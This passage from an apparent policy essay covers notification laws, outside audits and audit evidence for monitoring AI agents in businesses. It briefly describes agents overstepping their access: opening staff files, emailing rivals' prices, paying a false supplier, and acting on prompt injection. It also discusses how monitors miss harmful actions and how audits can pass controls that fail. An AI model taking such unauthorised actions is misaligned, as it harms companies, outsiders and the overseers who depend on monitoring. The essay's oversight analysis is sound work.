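These laws also work poorly when a company's own AI agent opens files it shouldn't. Washington state's law, like many others, makes an exception for an "employee or agent" who obtains personal information in good faith for the business, as long as nobody misuses it or passes it on. The legislators meant human agents, but if the purchasing agent opened the company's staff files while looking for a delivery address, the company could argue that under this exception it owed its staff no notice.

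In a data-breach report published on 9 November, the state attorney general's office recommended requiring businesses and organisations that use AI to tell residents if an AI agent gains access to their personal information without authorisation (Riley, 2026). The duty would depend on access, so nobody would have to prove that the agent had copied or misused anything.

The recommendation needs an act of the state legislature. The legal test should be whether the agent's task called for the access, because a company gives its agent credentials, which make almost anything the agent opens "authorised" in the technical sense that the Supreme Court used in *Van Buren*. The act should also define when an agent has accessed a person's data. Otherwise, a company whose agent briefly loads a folder of 10,000 customer records might have to send 10,000 letters about something no person ever saw, and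 people who receive many such letters will stop reading them.

Even a well-drafted version would cover only personal information. If the purchasing agent sends a rival the company's prices, or pays a false supplier, the company doesn't have to tell anyone, because no Washington residents have lost data.

### What to report when no law requires it

Official guidance also has gaps. In mid-October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of very capable agents. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written mainly for developers, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four AI companies reached someone other than the developer. The article also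 criticizes the practices for excluding actions caused by prompt injection from loss-of-control incidents because the agent is considered to have followed an instruction. Mitiga has an interest in selling help to victims, but both criticisms are fair.

The purchasing company can set its own rule to notify an affected outsider within 24 hours of any confirmed action that its agent took without permission, even if no law requires it. The first message needs only enough detail for the outsider to search its own logs, and the name of someone who will answer questions. It should go to a named security contact and, if nobody replies the same day, to a senior manager as well.

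That rule would only partly cover the order history that an agent e-mails to a glove seller. The seller already knows because it has the e-mail, but the rival sellers whose prices it now holds are the ones with a reason to complain. The company would have to decide, perhaps under its contracts, whether to tell them. It may well prefer to stay quiet, and at present nobody else outside the company would find out.

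### Who could check that the monitoring works

Incident reports cover only failures that somebody has noticed. An outsider has to test a monitor to learn whether it is missing harmful actions. Several laws, bills and pledges provide for outside checks, but most concern the companies that build the largest models.

Illinois has gone furthest towards making outside checks compulsory. SB 315 provides for annual outside audits of large model developers from 2028. The developers will presumably choose and pay the auditors, as companies do for financial audits. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework needs access to internal records, and might examine monitors like those OpenAI runs on its own agents. The audit would not cover the purchasing company's gateway, and may not cover an agent provider that builds on someone else's model.

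The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. Developers could choose among the approved bodies, so a body that failed many applicants might lose business to a more lenient one. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required auditors to register with the state, let the public report their misconduct, and barred them from taking a job with a company soon after auditing it. It would not have required any company to have an audit. SB 813's incentive to get certified would be safer if combined with AB 1405's rules on auditors. A company should check the final text of either bill before relying on it.

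President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and the companies largely police themselves. Neither the accord nor the Super Intelligence Force's October request for incident reports gives an auditor access to the monitors on a customer's agents.

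**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside an AI company for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Unlike a visitor who arrives after an incident, an evaluator who stays for months could see how staff respond to ordinary alerts.

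The value of embedding an outside evaluator in a company depends on the terms. METR's visit to OpenAI is the best available precedent, but its terms excluded the company's handling of the incident. An embedded evaluator should be free to examine the decision to let a run continue after an alert, and to disclose publicly when the company refuses a request. If the company can end the evaluator's access at any time, the evaluator has a reason to avoid asking the most awkward questions.

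Since October, two governments have moved towards independent checks on AI companies. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models, with penalties for companies that refuse. In Britain, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among ten gaps in the country's rules. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, notes that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it is not guaranteed to see a model before release or hear about incidents. The committee also wants mandatory incident reporting and controls on models that companies use internally.

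In both countries a public body would do the checking, so a developer could not choose a lenient auditor. But the institutes study models, and they would be overwhelmed if they also had to test the monitors of every business that buys an agent. Those businesses are not obliged to let outsiders check their monitoring, so they will have to arrange checks themselves or agree to them with a customer or insurer.

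### What an auditor should ask for

The most useful evidence comes from tests and from records that the agent cannot alter. An auditor of the purchasing company should ask for at least these items:

1. **A list of agents and their credentials**, which the auditor compares with the accounts that banks, cloud hosts and sellers have on record. An agent that is missing from the list probably has no monitor either.
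2. **Proof of coverage.** The auditor picks 200 payments from the bank's statement and looks for the monitor's decision on each one.
3. **Test results for the monitor**, including its detection rate and false-alarm rate, the cases it missed, and the versions of the agent and monitor under test.
4. **Measured time to stop**, from a drill outside working hours, with a separate figure for each step.
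5. **Every serious alert from the past year**, with the name of the person who decided what to do, the reason and the time.
6. **The incident record**, showing when the company learned of each incident and when it told the people affected.

The coverage test takes little effort and shows roughly what share of payments the monitor misses. If the monitor checked all 200 payments in the sample, that share is probably below 1.5%. If it missed 20, the share is about 10%, similar to the gap that METR and Redwood Research suspected in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The sample has to come from the bank because the monitor's own log would include only the payments it had seen.

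The record of alerts would have been the most revealing item at OpenAI, because only the record of what staff decided after the 27 June alert would have shown the failure. A test of the detection rate would have counted that alert as a success.

The auditor should also ask how the company preserves evidence. If the agent provider deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year will find only the last 30 days of logs. A NIST workshop in May found that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can respond differently to the same conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also wanted clearer contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' responsibilities.

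### Cost, secrecy and certified paperwork

If a yearly audit takes a reviewer four days at 1,500 dollars a day, a small company spends 6,000 dollars and several days of staff time each year. That is reasonable for agents that can spend 20,000 dollars in an hour, but excessive for an agent that drafts meeting notes. The agent provider could pay for one audit of the features all its customers share. Each customer would then need to check only its own settings, recipient list and response to alerts, perhaps with help from the accountant who already audits its payments.

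Companies also have good reasons to limit what an auditor sees and publishes. The records contain prices, private messages and customers' details, and a list of the attacks that a monitor misses would help attackers. The auditor can read the records on the company's computers and publish how often the monitor misses attacks without describing the individual cases. But the company should not be the only judge of what is too sensitive. If it removes something, the auditor should disclose the removal and the reason in the published report, as METR did for some of the material OpenAI removed.

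The strongest objection is that audits often check documents rather than test whether controls work. Knight Capital's controls had passed the firm's own review before its 45-minute failure, and an AI audit could also pass controls that later fail. A policy requiring approval for risky payments, a training certificate for each reviewer and a dashboard showing no problems would satisfy a checklist, even if the reviewers approve nearly everything.

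An auditor can reduce this risk by running some of the tests personally. For example, the auditor could write 50 planted events that the company has never seen, send them through the live gateway with payments blocked, and trigger one serious alert at an unexpected hour. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace one who sets hard tests, so it would be better for a customer, an insurer or a regulator to choose the auditor, even when the company pays.

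A good audit result also stops applying if the company replaces the model inside its agent, which could happen within a week. So the audit report should name the versions the auditor tested, and the company should send the auditor the figures from its own later tests.
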